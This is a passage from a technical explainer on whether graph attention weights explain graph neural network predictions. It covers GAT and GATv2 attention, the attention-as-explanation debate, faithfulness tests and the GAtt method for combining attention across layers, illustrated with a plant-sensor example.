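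The unexpected ranking is weak evidence against GNNExplainer, because the neighbours' average and the core number also depend on how links are distributed, so a network could use them to tell the graphs apart. Faber and colleagues raise the same objection to planted answers. The changes between seeds are harder to interpret. As Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge, either the retrained network relied on different features or GNNExplainer's search reached a different solution. If the network relied on different features, a faithful explanation has to change too. A plant that retrains its network every month could get a new explanation for the same kind of alarm because the network has switched from one redundant gauge to the other.

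GNNExplainer's explanations can vary because of randomness in the explainer or because the network was retrained. Engineers can separate the two causes by running GNNExplainer several times on one saved network and then on several retrained ones. Nerini and colleagues found high average agreement between repeated runs on a fixed network, which suggests that retraining accounts for much of the variation, although their tasks were different.

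## How does graph attention weigh neighbours, and why can a large weight mislead?

The methods described so far need extra computation after the network has made its prediction, and some give different answers on different runs. A trained graph attention network, by contrast, computes its attention weights while making the forecast, and the same readings always produce the same weights. These weights also look like a list of how much each neighbour contributed. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), who introduced the design in *Graph Attention Networks*, wrote that analysing the weights may make the network easier to interpret, but that a proper interpretation would require knowledge of the field the data comes from. They left that to future work.

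### From scores to weights

A layer of their network, the GAT, updates node *i* in three steps. First it computes a score for each neighbour *j*:

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathbf{a}^{\top}[W h_i \,\Vert\, W h_j]\big)$$

The learned matrix *W* transforms the representation of each node, and ‖ joins the two results into one long list. The learned vector **a** turns this list into a single number. LeakyReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and multiplies a negative one by 0.2. The second step, called softmax, turns the scores into attention weights:

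$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

The third step is the weighted sum, followed by a nonlinear function σ:

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij}\, W h_j\Big)$$

The message from *j* is therefore $W h_j$, and the weight sets that message's share of the sum. In a GAT, *N*(*i*) includes node *i* itself. If the tank's scores are 3 for the pipe, 2 for the outlet and 1 for itself, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, and a node that scores 1 higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight.

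Most GATs run several copies of this procedure in parallel. Each copy is called a head and has its own *W* and **a**. The layer joins the heads' outputs into one list, or averages them if it is the last layer. Veličković and colleagues found that using several heads made training more stable. Their model for Cora, the citation dataset, has eight heads in its first layer, so each edge has eight weights there. When they drew the citation graph, they set each line's thickness by adding the weights from all eight heads in both directions, so a thick line does not show which head or direction the large weights came from.

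Adding up heads also assumes that they matter equally. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers switched off the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed very little to performance. If the same is true of a GAT, a large average weight could come from heads that later layers hardly use.

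### Why all nodes rank shared neighbours alike

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved that the GAT score has a surprising limitation. The proof takes only a few lines. Cut the vector **a** into two halves, $\mathbf{a}_1$ for the receiver and $\mathbf{a}_2$ for the neighbour. The score becomes

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(r_i + s_j), \qquad r_i = \mathbf{a}_1^{\top} W h_i, \qquad s_j = \mathbf{a}_2^{\top} W h_j$$

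The term $r_i$ depends only on the receiver and $s_j$ only on the neighbour. If all the sums are positive, LeakyReLU changes nothing and $\exp(r_i)$ cancels from the softmax's numerator and denominator, so the receiver has no effect on the weights. If some sums are negative, the receiver does affect the weights, but LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so the neighbour with the largest $s_j$ still gets the largest weight.

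Suppose two tanks both have edges to the same three flow meters, whose terms $s_j$ are 2, 1 and 0. The receiver's term is 1 for the first tank and −5 for the second. Leaving out the tanks' own messages, the weights are:

| | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tank | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Second tank | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The second tank spreads its weight more evenly, but it cannot give meter 2 or meter 3 the largest weight, even if meter 3 measures its only inflow. Brody and colleagues call this static attention, meaning that the ranking is the same for every receiver. The ranking can still change over time because each $s_j$ depends on the current readings. Meter 3 may rank first an hour later, but it will then rank first for both tanks.

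*Convolution, attention and structure embedding* (2019) describes the same score as a more general formula without the term that multiplies the receiver's representation by the neighbour's. With that term, receivers with values of 1 and −1 would rank the same neighbours in opposite orders, which a sum of two separate terms cannot produce.

Using several heads partly makes up for the limitation. The proof applies to each head separately, so one head can give the most weight to meter 1 and another to meter 3, and later layers can draw on either. Brody and colleagues tested this with a lookup task. One row of nodes holds pairs of a letter and a number, a second row holds only letters, and the network must give each node in the second row the number that belongs to its letter. Every node in one row has an edge to every node in the other, so each receiver must select a different neighbour. A GAT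 with one head could not fit the training data, while one with eight heads fitted it but did poorly on new graphs.

This affects how much an operator can infer from a pattern of weights. A GAT with one head ranks shared neighbours in the same order at every tank, so if the pump gauge has the largest weight at ten different tanks, those weights are not ten separate findings that the pump matters.

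### What GATv2 changes

Brody and colleagues' remedy, GATv2, changes the order of the operations:

$$e_{ij} = \mathbf{a}^{\top}\, \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W [h_i \,\Vert\, h_j]\big)$$

LeakyReLU now comes before the vector **a**, so the score no longer reduces to one term for the receiver plus one for the neighbour. A small hand-made example shows the difference. Let each node have a single value, let *W* compute the two differences $h_i - h_j$ and $h_j - h_i$, and let **a** be (−1, −1). One of the differences is positive and keeps its size, and the other is negative and shrinks to a fifth, so the score is

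$$e_{ij} = -0.8\,|h_i - h_j|$$

The closer a neighbour's value is to the receiver's, the higher its score. If two neighbours have values of 2 and 8, a receiver with a value of 3 gives them scores of −0.8 and −4, while a receiver with a value of 7 gives them −4 and −0.8, so the two receivers rank the neighbours in opposite orders.

Brody and colleagues call this dynamic attention. A layer has it if, for any assignment of one preferred neighbour to each receiver, some choice of learned weights gives each receiver its highest score for that neighbour. They prove that a GATv2 layer can meet this condition for any set of nodes. A trained GATv2 may still rank neighbours the same way for every receiver if that was good enough for the training data, because the theorem only covers what the layer can express. On the lookup task, GATv2 reached 100% accuracy with a single head, even with 100 letters.

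On ordinary benchmarks, GATv2 also beat GAT. When predicting 13 molecular properties, for example, its error was 11.5% lower on average, although GAT did better on one property. Networks without attention sometimes beat both. On one dataset for predicting missing links, a network that averages each node's neighbours scored 48.1, and the best GATv2 scored 42.9. Brody and colleagues suspect that attention helps most where nodes have many neighbours, because there are more to choose from. They recommend GAT if the same nodes are influential everywhere and GATv2 if each node needs its own ranking of neighbours.

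Someone who wants to read the weights may prefer static attention, even though it is the weaker mechanism. Magister and Liò (2026) deliberately use static attention with a single head in *Concept Graph Convolutions*, because one ranking for the whole graph is easier to interpret than a different one for every node. But whether a large weight means a large influence depends on the weighted sum, which GAT and GATv2 both use.

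### Three neighbours and several rankings

Suppose a node has three neighbours, A, B and C, with attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and single-number messages of 0.1, 5 and −2. If no nonlinear function follows the sum, the output is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.36.

| Neighbour | Weight | Message | Contribution (weight × message) | Change in output if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | +1.89 |
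| B | 0.3 | 5 | 1.50 | −1.56 |
| C | 0.1 | −2 | −0.20 | +0.37 |

A ranks first by weight but last by contribution, because its message is close to zero and adds almost nothing to the output even with a weight of 0.6. B contributes the most. A ranks first again by the effect of deletion, for a reason that can't be read from its weight: its near-zero message took up most of the average and kept the output low. When A is deleted, the softmax redistributes its 0.6 to the other two nodes, so B's weight rises to 0.75 and C's to 0.25, and the output becomes 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × (−2) = 3.25.

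The effect of deleting neighbour *j* can be written in terms of the output *o* and the message $m_j$:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1 - \alpha_j}\,(o - m_j)$$

The effect of deleting a neighbour depends on both its weight and how far its message is from the output. If the message equals the output, deleting the neighbour has no effect, however large its weight. For example, if A's message were 3.25 instead of 0.1, the output would also be 3.25. A would have the largest weight and the largest contribution (1.95), but deleting it would change nothing, because B and C alone average 3.25.

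The contribution shows how much A's message adds to the value of 1.36, which is useful to an engineer checking the calculation. The deletion shows what the layer would compute if the edge were missing and the remaining neighbours took over its weight, which is useful to someone about to remove the edge from the graph. If the engineer deleted A's message without redistributing its weight, the output would fall by 0.06, which equals A's contribution.

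A change in A's reading is a different matter, because the reading feeds into both the message and the score. Suppose that a small rise in a neighbour's reading raises its message and its score by the same amount. The slope of the output is then

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial x_j} = \alpha_j + \alpha_j\,(m_j - o)$$

The first part comes from the message and the second from the shift in the weights. For A, the slope is 0.6 − 0.756 = −0.156. The output falls when A's reading rises because A's weight grows and B's shrinks. With the weights held constant, the slope would be +0.6. For B, the full slope is 1.39, so B matters most by this measure.

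### What else a weight leaves out

Attention weights are never negative, so they don't show whether a neighbour raises or lowers the forecast. In the example, B and C have opposite effects on the forecast, and only their messages show this. Messages are usually long lists of numbers, however, so a message has no single sign, and its effect on the forecast depends on what the later layers do with each number.

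As in the two-layer average, the pipe's second-layer message to the tank also carries data from the pump and the tank, so the weight on that message does not apply to the flow meter's data alone. The pump has no direct edge to the tank, so it has no weight of its own there, and an engineer needs a rule for combining weights across layers to score it.

A node's own inputs can bypass attention. Veličković and colleagues used skip connections in their network for protein data. These connections carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. If the tank's forecast of 4.3 consists of 4.0 from its own history along such a route and 0.3 from the attention layer, a weight of 0.9 on the pipe applies only to the 0.3. The weights don't show how much the neighbours matter to the whole forecast.

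When neighbours are correlated, the training data only partly determines their weights. Let A and B be two redundant gauges that both send the message 5, while C still sends −2. Any split of 0.9 between A and B gives the same output of 4.3, so weights of 0.6 and 0.3 fit the training data as well as 0.1 and 0.8. With weights of 0.6 and 0.3, deleting A lowers the output by 1.05 and deleting B lowers it by 0.30, but deleting both lowers it by 6.3.

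The weights also don't measure how many neighbours a node has. Plettenberg, Köhler and colleagues (2025) prove in *Flow-Attentional Graph Neural Networks* that a weighted average cannot distinguish a set of neighbours from the same set repeated several times. If we leave out each tank's own message, a tank with one inflow pipe that reads 5 gets the same result as a tank with three such pipes, because each pipe's weight falls from 1 to 1/3 even though three times as much water flows in.

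Plettenberg and colleagues therefore normalise over the edges that leave a sender instead of those that arrive at a receiver:

$$\beta_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N_{\text{out}}(j)} \exp(e_{kj})}$$

Each node's message is then divided among its recipients, with weights that sum to 1. This improved predictions for power grids and electronic circuits. However, a large weight now means that much of the sender's message goes to that receiver, not that much of the receiver's information comes from that sender. For example, a sensor with only one outgoing edge always has a weight of 1 on that edge, whatever it measures.

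### The dispute over attention in language models

The debate over whether attention explains predictions began in research on language models, and much of what people now say about graphs comes from it. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

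Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a representation of each word. An attention layer then averages these representations. For comparison, they used a simple model that represents each word without using the others. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows some of their results. Where there are two classes, it gives the range across both.

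| Task | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, simple model | Attention and deleting words, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Type of anaemia, from hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

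Agreement is weak in the BiLSTM and much stronger in the simple model. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because the BiLSTM mixes information from all the words before the attention layer weights them. A large weight on a word's position then applies to a representation that may hold information from anywhere in the text. They held the attention weights constant when computing the gradients, which in the three-neighbour example would leave out the part of the slope that comes from shifting weights. Their deletion test does not have this limitation and gave similar results.

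For the second condition, they first shuffled the weights at random 100 times for each text and found that the prediction often barely changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while keeping the output within 0.01, or within 0.05 for questions, and found them for many texts. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the model gave the same output for both. Diabetes diagnoses were an exception. When the model judged that a patient had diabetes, its prediction depended on a few telling words, and moving the weights away from them changed the prediction.

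The same search is easy in the example with three neighbours. The weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an output of 1.36, and so do the weights 0, 0.48 and 0.52. In the second set, A has no weight and C has the largest.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test of whether the weights correctly rank the inputs of the attention layer itself, whatever mixing took place before it. They set chosen weights to zero and renormalised the rest, as in the deletion column above, then checked whether a text classifier's answer changed. Removing the item with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in their main model, where attention usually covered ten sentences or fewer, neither removal changed the answer in 84% to 90% of cases.

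Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the answer changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by weight was better than a random order but often much worse than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model that mixed words beforehand, the gradient order changed the answer with fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the weight order did. In models without such mixing, the weights did about as well as gradients or better. They also tried ranking by the product of weight and gradient, which often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient alone. In the three-neighbour example, the gradient with respect to a weight is the message, so this product is the contribution.

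Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object mainly to how Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and chose new ones separately for each text. A real model computes the weights for every text with the same learned parameters, so finding alternative weights for one text does not show that the model could have produced them. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that such adversarial weights perform less reliably than learned ones. Jain and Wallace had conceded that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternatives, and that a prediction might have more than one valid explanation.

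The reply weakens one argument against attention but doesn't establish that attention is faithful. Magister and Liò summarise its position as saying that whether attention is faithful depends on the test, such as whether a model with equal weights does as well or whether models trained from different seeds learn similar weights. The objection to invented weights doesn't affect the low correlations or the results of Serrano and Smith, because neither depends on such weights.

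### Which arguments apply to graphs

The argument about mixing applies directly, because message passing combines data from different sensors by design, much as the BiLSTM combines information from different words. In the first layer of a network that encodes each sensor's history separately, a message contains data from only one sensor, as in Jain and Wallace's simple model. From the second layer on, it contains data from several. One would therefore expect attention weights to be most informative in one-layer networks and less informative in deeper ones. But even in the simple text models, the weights' agreement with gradients was mostly between 0.5 and 0.8, so using a single layer doesn't guarantee that the weights are informative.

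The argument from alternative weights applies less easily to graphs than to text. If messages are lists of *d* numbers, another set of weights gives the same sum only if it satisfies *d* + 1 equations, one for each number and one because the weights add up to 1. Many sets of weights can do this for a text with hundreds of words, but normally only one can for a sensor with four neighbours and messages of 64 numbers, so different weights would change the sensor's representation. They might not change the forecast, which is a single number. If a linear formula turns the representation into the forecast, only two equations remain, and three neighbours are enough for different weights to give the same forecast.

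Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection is stronger for a GAT than for a text model, because all nodes share the same parameters. To give C a larger weight than A at one tank, a GAT head would have to do the same at every node that has both as neighbours, which would probably make the forecasts there worse. GATv2 is more flexible, but it still computes every node's weights from the same **a** and *W*.

Neither pair of researchers tested the full form of attention that a GAT uses. The text models had one attention layer that mattered, at the end, whereas a GAT applies attention at every node in every layer. Serrano and Smith say that models with several heads, or with attention in lower layers, could behave differently. Their test also looks for a change of class, and they warn that it is too coarse where almost any removal alters the output, as in a forecast. An engineer could instead record how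 far the forecast moves, or how many removals it takes to push the residual across the alarm threshold.

### Testing for the wrong sign

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, concentrate on the missing sign. They argue that a faithful explanation has to get two things right: how much an input matters, and whether it supports the prediction or works against it. Earlier tests checked only the first. Their test takes the input $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute terms, removes it, and measures how the model's confidence in its original answer *ŷ* changes:

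$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If the score is positive, removing the input should lower the confidence, so Δ*C* should be positive. The explanation fails if the score and Δ*C* have opposite signs.

The three neighbours can serve as an example, with the output in place of the confidence. Neighbour A ranks first by attention weight, with a score of +0.6, but deleting it raises the output from 1.36 to 3.25, so Δ*C* is −1.89 and the explanation fails. Neighbour B ranks first by contribution, with a score of +1.5. Deleting it lowers the output by 1.56, so that explanation passes. The result depends on how the neighbour is removed. If the remaining weights are not renormalised, deleting A lowers the output by 0.06, and the attention-weight explanation also passes.

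To avoid depending on one method of removing an input, Liu and colleagues average over three: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a blank. They compared nine explanation methods on nine text and image datasets, but did not test graph networks. Raw attention was among the worst, and multiplying attention by its gradient greatly reduced the number of failures. Raw attention scores low partly because it cannot be negative, so it fails whenever its top input works against the prediction. The failure still matters in practice, because an operator who reads a weight of 0.6 on A as the reason for a high forecast has the direction wrong.

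### When attention can tell useful edges from useless ones

All of this assumes that the network has learned sensible weights, which it can't always do. The scores depend only on the representations of the two nodes, so attention can't separate useful edges from useless ones if those representations don't differ in the right way.

Suppose a graph contains two equally large groups of sensors, and only edges within a group are useful. Each sensor has one reading, which varies around its group's mean with a standard deviation of 1. If we judge edges by assigning each sensor to the group with the nearer mean, we get 0.3% of them wrong when the means are 6 apart. When the means are 1 apart, we get 43% wrong, which is hardly better than guessing.

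In *Graph Attention Retrospective* (2022), Fountoulakis and colleagues study random graphs in which each node belongs to one of two classes. They prove that when the classes' features are far enough apart, graph attention can keep the weights of edges within a class and sharply reduce the weights of edges between classes. They also prove that no attention mechanism can separate the two kinds of edge when the features are too close together. Attention is therefore most reliable where the nodes' own features already largely reveal their classes. Treating only edges within a class as useful is also too narrow for a plant, where a pump gauge can be the best predictor of a tank level although the two sensors measure different things.

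Brody and colleagues also trained networks on graphs with false edges added between random nodes. All the networks became less accurate as the number of false edges grew, but GATv2 lost less accuracy than GAT. They suggest that dynamic attention can distinguish false edges from real ones, although they did not check whether the false edges had smaller weights.

Even where separation is possible, training may not achieve it. Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, studied attention that gives a weight to each node of a graph, using simple tasks whose conditions they could control. Attention made almost no difference or even did harm under typical conditions. It improved accuracy by more than 60% on some tasks under favourable conditions, but training on the prediction alone was often not enough to achieve this. The improvement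 often required a very good starting point or training the weights directly towards the right nodes.

On the protein data, Veličković and colleagues' GAT reached an F1 score of 0.973. The same architecture, trained separately with equal weights for all neighbours, reached 0.934, so most of the performance was possible without choosing among neighbours. An engineer can repeat this comparison for a forecasting network. If the version with equal weights forecasts just as well, the task does not require the network to single out particular sensors, and a striking pattern of weights needs some other explanation. But the network trained with attention still uses its weights in every forecast, so an operator cannot use the comparison to find out which sensors a given forecast relied on.

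## Do attention weights combined across layers track what the model uses?

A two-layer GAT computes two weights for every edge, one in each layer. Getting a single score per edge requires combining them, and researchers have mostly averaged them, as Ying and colleagues did when attention ranked last on BA-Shapes. A better way of combining the weights could show whether that poor result came from attention itself or only from the averaging.

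### What averaging over layers loses

The averaging network in the four-sensor plant behaves like a GAT that weights each node's inputs equally. Counting themselves, the tank and the pipe have three inputs each, so each input gets 1/3, while the pump and the outlet have two, so each gets 1/2. The weights are the same in both layers, so averaging over layers leaves them unchanged. The edge from tank to outlet therefore scores 1/2 and the edge from pipe to tank only 1/3, even when the forecast is about the tank.

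That order is wrong for the tank. Half of the tank-to-outlet score comes from the second-layer weight, which doesn't affect the tank's forecast. Information sent from the tank to the outlet in the first layer can return to the tank, but the outlet's message then makes up only a third of the tank's average. Layer averaging doesn't account for this reduction or for how often each edge occurs in the computation tree.

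### Multiplying weights along each path

Shin and colleagues propose a replacement called GAtt. It finds every place where an edge occurs in the target's computation tree, multiplies the edge's weight there by the weights of all later edges on the way to the target, and adds up the results:

$$\phi_{i,j}^{v} = \sum_{m=1}^{L}\ \sum_{\lambda \in \Lambda_v^{m}(i \to j)} \alpha[\lambda](1)\ \prod_{k=2}^{m} \alpha[\lambda](k)$$

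Here *v* is the target and *L* is the number of layers. The set $\Lambda_v^{m}(i \to j)$ contains the paths of length *m* that begin with the edge from *i* to *j* and end at *v*. For a path $\lambda$, $\alpha[\lambda](k)$ is the attention weight of the *k*-th edge in the layer where the message crosses that edge.

Their worked example comes from a two-layer GAT trained on the Infection benchmark. The target is node 27, and the edge runs from node 40 to node 27. In the second layer, this edge leads straight to the target with a weight of 0.25. In the first layer it has a weight of 0.9, but the message then has to pass through node 27's own self-loop in the second layer, which also has a weight of 0.25. The score is

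$$0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.475$$

The layer average would be (0.25 + 0.9)/2 = 0.575. The edge from node 70 to node 40, one step further out, occurs only once in the tree. Its message has to cross the edge from 40 to 27, so its score cannot exceed 0.25, however large its first-layer weight is.

Listing all the paths would be slow, but matrix multiplication adds them up automatically. Let **A**(*l*) be the table of attention weights in layer *l*, with a row for each receiver and a column for each sender. Shin and colleagues define $\mathbf{C}_L(0)$ as the identity matrix and $\mathbf{C}_L(k) = \mathbf{A}(L)\,\mathbf{A}(L-1)\cdots\mathbf{A}(L-k+1)$, and prove that

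$$\phi_{i,j}^{v} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[\mathbf{C}_L(L-m)\big]_{v,j}\,\big[\mathbf{A}(m)\big]_{j,i}$$

The second factor is the edge's weight in layer *m*, and the first is the share of node *j*'s value after that layer that reaches the target. With the tank as target, the plant's edges get these scores:

| Edge | Average over layers | GAtt |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe → tank | 0.33 | 0.33 + 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.44 |
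| Outlet → tank | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Tank → outlet | 0.50 | 0.33 × 0.50 = 0.17 |
| Pump → pipe | 0.33 | 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.11 |
| Pipe → pump | 0.50 | 0 |

GAtt ranks the edges leading into the tank highest. It gives the edge from pipe to pump a score of 0 because messages along that edge cannot reach the tank within two layers. The scores also depend on which node is being forecast. If the forecast were for the outlet, the edge from tank to outlet would score 0.75.

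GAtt combines attention weights correctly across layers, but it leaves out the messages. In a one-layer network, its score is just the attention weight, so neighbour A in the earlier three-neighbour example would still rank first with 0.6, although its message adds only 0.06 to the output. The scores are never negative, and if self-loops are included, they add up to the number of layers whatever the forecast is. They therefore can't show how much of a forecast of 4.3 came from the pump, or whether the pump raised or lowered it.

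### Attention rollout in transformers

A similar calculation already existed for transformers, the networks behind modern language models. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all layers to estimate how much each input word contributes to the final representation. Because a transformer layer adds its input to its output, the method first averages each attention matrix with the identity matrix.

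Without that mixing, rollout would give the plant's tank, outlet, pipe and pump readings weights of 7/18, 5/18, 4/18 and 2/18, the same as in the earlier table for the averaging network. With it, the tank's own share would rise from 0.39 to 0.51. The even split is an assumption, since a real layer's input can be much larger or smaller than what attention adds to it. GAtt has no mixing term and would need one for a GNN with skip connections.

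Rollout scores input nodes, whereas GAtt scores edges and includes the messages that enter in later layers. Shin and colleagues argue that GNNs need their own method because their messages travel only along the graph's edges. In a transformer, every word can normally attend to every other word, so each connection occurs in every layer and no input is further away than another. The two methods still share a simple principle, and *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (2025) applies it to both kinds of network by multiplying attention matrices across layers.

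Rollout's results varied widely between two models. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a blank and measured the change in the prediction. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the final layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. For a model that predicts whether a review is positive, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlation was 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout. They advise caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

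*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout gives an image the same scores whichever class is being explained. GAtt has this limitation too. If a decoder turns the tank's final vector into forecasts for the next twelve readings, GAtt gives all twelve forecasts the same explanation.

### Tests on seven datasets

Shin and colleagues tested GAtt on graph neural networks that classify nodes. Four of their datasets are citation networks, and three are sets of linked web pages from university computer science departments. They trained GATs and GATv2s with a single head and two or three layers. For 100 random target nodes in each dataset, they weakened the attention on one edge at a time and recorded how much the probability of the predicted class fell. The table shows the correlation between this fall and the edge scores in two-layer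 networks.

| Dataset | GAT: GAtt | GAT: averaging | GATv2: GAtt | GATv2: averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

In GATs, GAtt's correlations range from 0.69 to 0.88, compared with 0.08 to 0.37 for averaging. Three-layer GATs give similar results. In two-layer GATv2s, GAtt's correlations are only 0.05 to 0.27. These are still higher than those for averaging, but a correlation of 0.1 is of little use for judging a single edge.

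Shin and colleagues attribute the difference to GAT's static attention. They argue that its weights behave more predictably because every receiver ranks shared neighbours in the same order. They did not test this explanation separately. If it is right, GATv2's more capable attention mechanism is harder to interpret, which is a drawback for an engineer who chose it because each sensor needs its own ranking of neighbours.

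Even the high correlations can mislead, because they are Pearson correlations, which a few edges with very large scores and effects can dominate. On Arxiv, the two-layer GAT's correlation of 0.78 drops to 0.26 when Shin and colleagues compare ranks instead. GAtt can therefore identify the few strongest edges in a large neighbourhood and still rank the rest poorly.

They also checked whether the scores predict which edges change the predicted class when weakened. GAtt did much better on this measure with GATv2, reaching AUCs between 0.73 and 0.997 in two-layer networks. But random scores, which should get about 0.5, got 0.13 on Pubmed. A deviation this large suggests that very few edges changed the class, so GAtt's 0.997 there would also be based on very few cases.

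### What the test changes

In the test, Shin and colleagues set an edge's raw attention score to zero before the softmax. They didn't remove any nodes or edges because they wanted to avoid graphs unlike those in the training data. The attention weights still add up to 1, as they do in normal operation, but the edge keeps a nonzero weight because exp(0) = 1.

How much weight remains depends on the other scores. In the earlier example, the tank gave the pipe, the outlet and itself scores of 3, 2 and 1, so the pipe's weight was 0.67. Adding the same number to all three scores leaves the weights and the forecast unchanged, but it changes the test:

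| Scores for pipe, outlet and tank | Pipe's weight before | Pipe's weight after its score becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 6 | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| −1, −2, −3 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The test almost deletes the pipe's message in the first row and strengthens it in the last. Two tanks with identical weights and forecasts could therefore get very different test results.

This could explain part of GATv2's weak results. GAT's last step in calculating scores is LeakyReLU, which brings negative scores closer to zero by dividing them by five. GATv2 has no such final step. In the earlier hand-made GATv2 layer, one receiver's two neighbours had scores of −0.8 and −4. If the receiver's own message is left out, the second neighbour has a weight of 0.04, and setting its score to zero raises that weight to 0.69. Anyone repeating the experiment could record the weights before and after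 setting scores to zero to see how often this happens in trained networks.

Setting a score to zero can also lower a large attention weight more than a small one. With scores of 3, 2 and 1, it can lower the pipe's weight by 0.58, but it lowers the tank's own weight of 0.09 by only about 0.06. Some correlation between GAtt and the fall in confidence would therefore appear even if all the messages were equally informative.

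For GATs, the experiment shows that GAtt predicts well where changing the attention will change the output most. It doesn't show how the prediction would respond if a sensor failed or its readings changed, because in the experiment the node's data still travel through the network along its other edges. Changing one edge at a time also can't reveal when two gauges can substitute for each other.

*Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) tests learned weights by removing neighbours. On one dataset, removing the neighbour with the largest weight lowered the predicted probability 12.2 times as much as removing a random one. The ratio fell to 3.0 for the ten highest-weighted neighbours, and the effect was weaker on a second dataset. The network is an additive model, so these results don't carry over to a GAT, but the same procedure would work on one.

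### Which part of GAtt helps

Shin and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of GAtt. One adds up an edge's weights wherever it occurs in the tree, without multiplying by the later weights. The other keeps the multiplication but averages over the occurrences instead of adding them up. The table shows how each version's scores correlate with the fall in confidence for GATs.

| Dataset and layers | GAtt | No multiplication | Average over occurrences | Average over layers |
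|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 2 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Cora, 3 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Citeseer, 2 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Citeseer, 3 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Pubmed, 2 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Pubmed, 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

In a two-layer network, the version without multiplication is very close to plain averaging. For an edge that ends at the target, it is exactly twice the layer average. For every other edge, it leaves out the second-layer weight, which the prediction never uses, and it gives 0 to edges whose messages can't reach the target. Leaving out these unused weights is enough to raise the correlation on Cora from 0.18 to 0.77, so most of the failure of averaging in two-layer networks came from counting them. In three-layer networks, multiplication matters more because messages pass through more weights on the way to the target.

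It is less clear how much of GAtt's success comes from the learned attention. The plant's scores show that GAtt gives higher scores to edges near the target even when all the weights are equal. In the Infection example, node 27 has three neighbours and a self-loop, and its second-layer weights are all roughly 0.25, as equal weighting would give. Attention was not uniform everywhere, since the first-layer weight from node 40 to node 27 was 0.9. A useful control would compute GAtt with equal weights in place of the learned ones and test it on the same trained network. If the control did as well, the correlations would mainly reflect the shape of the graph. Shin and colleagues compared GAtt only with random scores, layer averaging and the two reduced versions.

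Their experiments with several heads leave the same question open. In three-layer GATs with four heads, they kept one head per layer and varied which one. The results barely changed, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0003, and they conclude that the heads probably had similar weights. Heads that all weigh neighbours almost equally would also produce this result. More heads also weakened GAtt in deeper networks. On Pubmed, the three-layer GAT's correlation fell from 0.85 with one head to 0.60 with eight.

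### Comparison with post-hoc methods

Shin and colleagues also compared GAtt with post-hoc methods on BA-Shapes and Infection, using three-layer networks. The table gives each method's AUC for finding the planted edges. FastDnX trains a simpler copy of the network and explains the copy.

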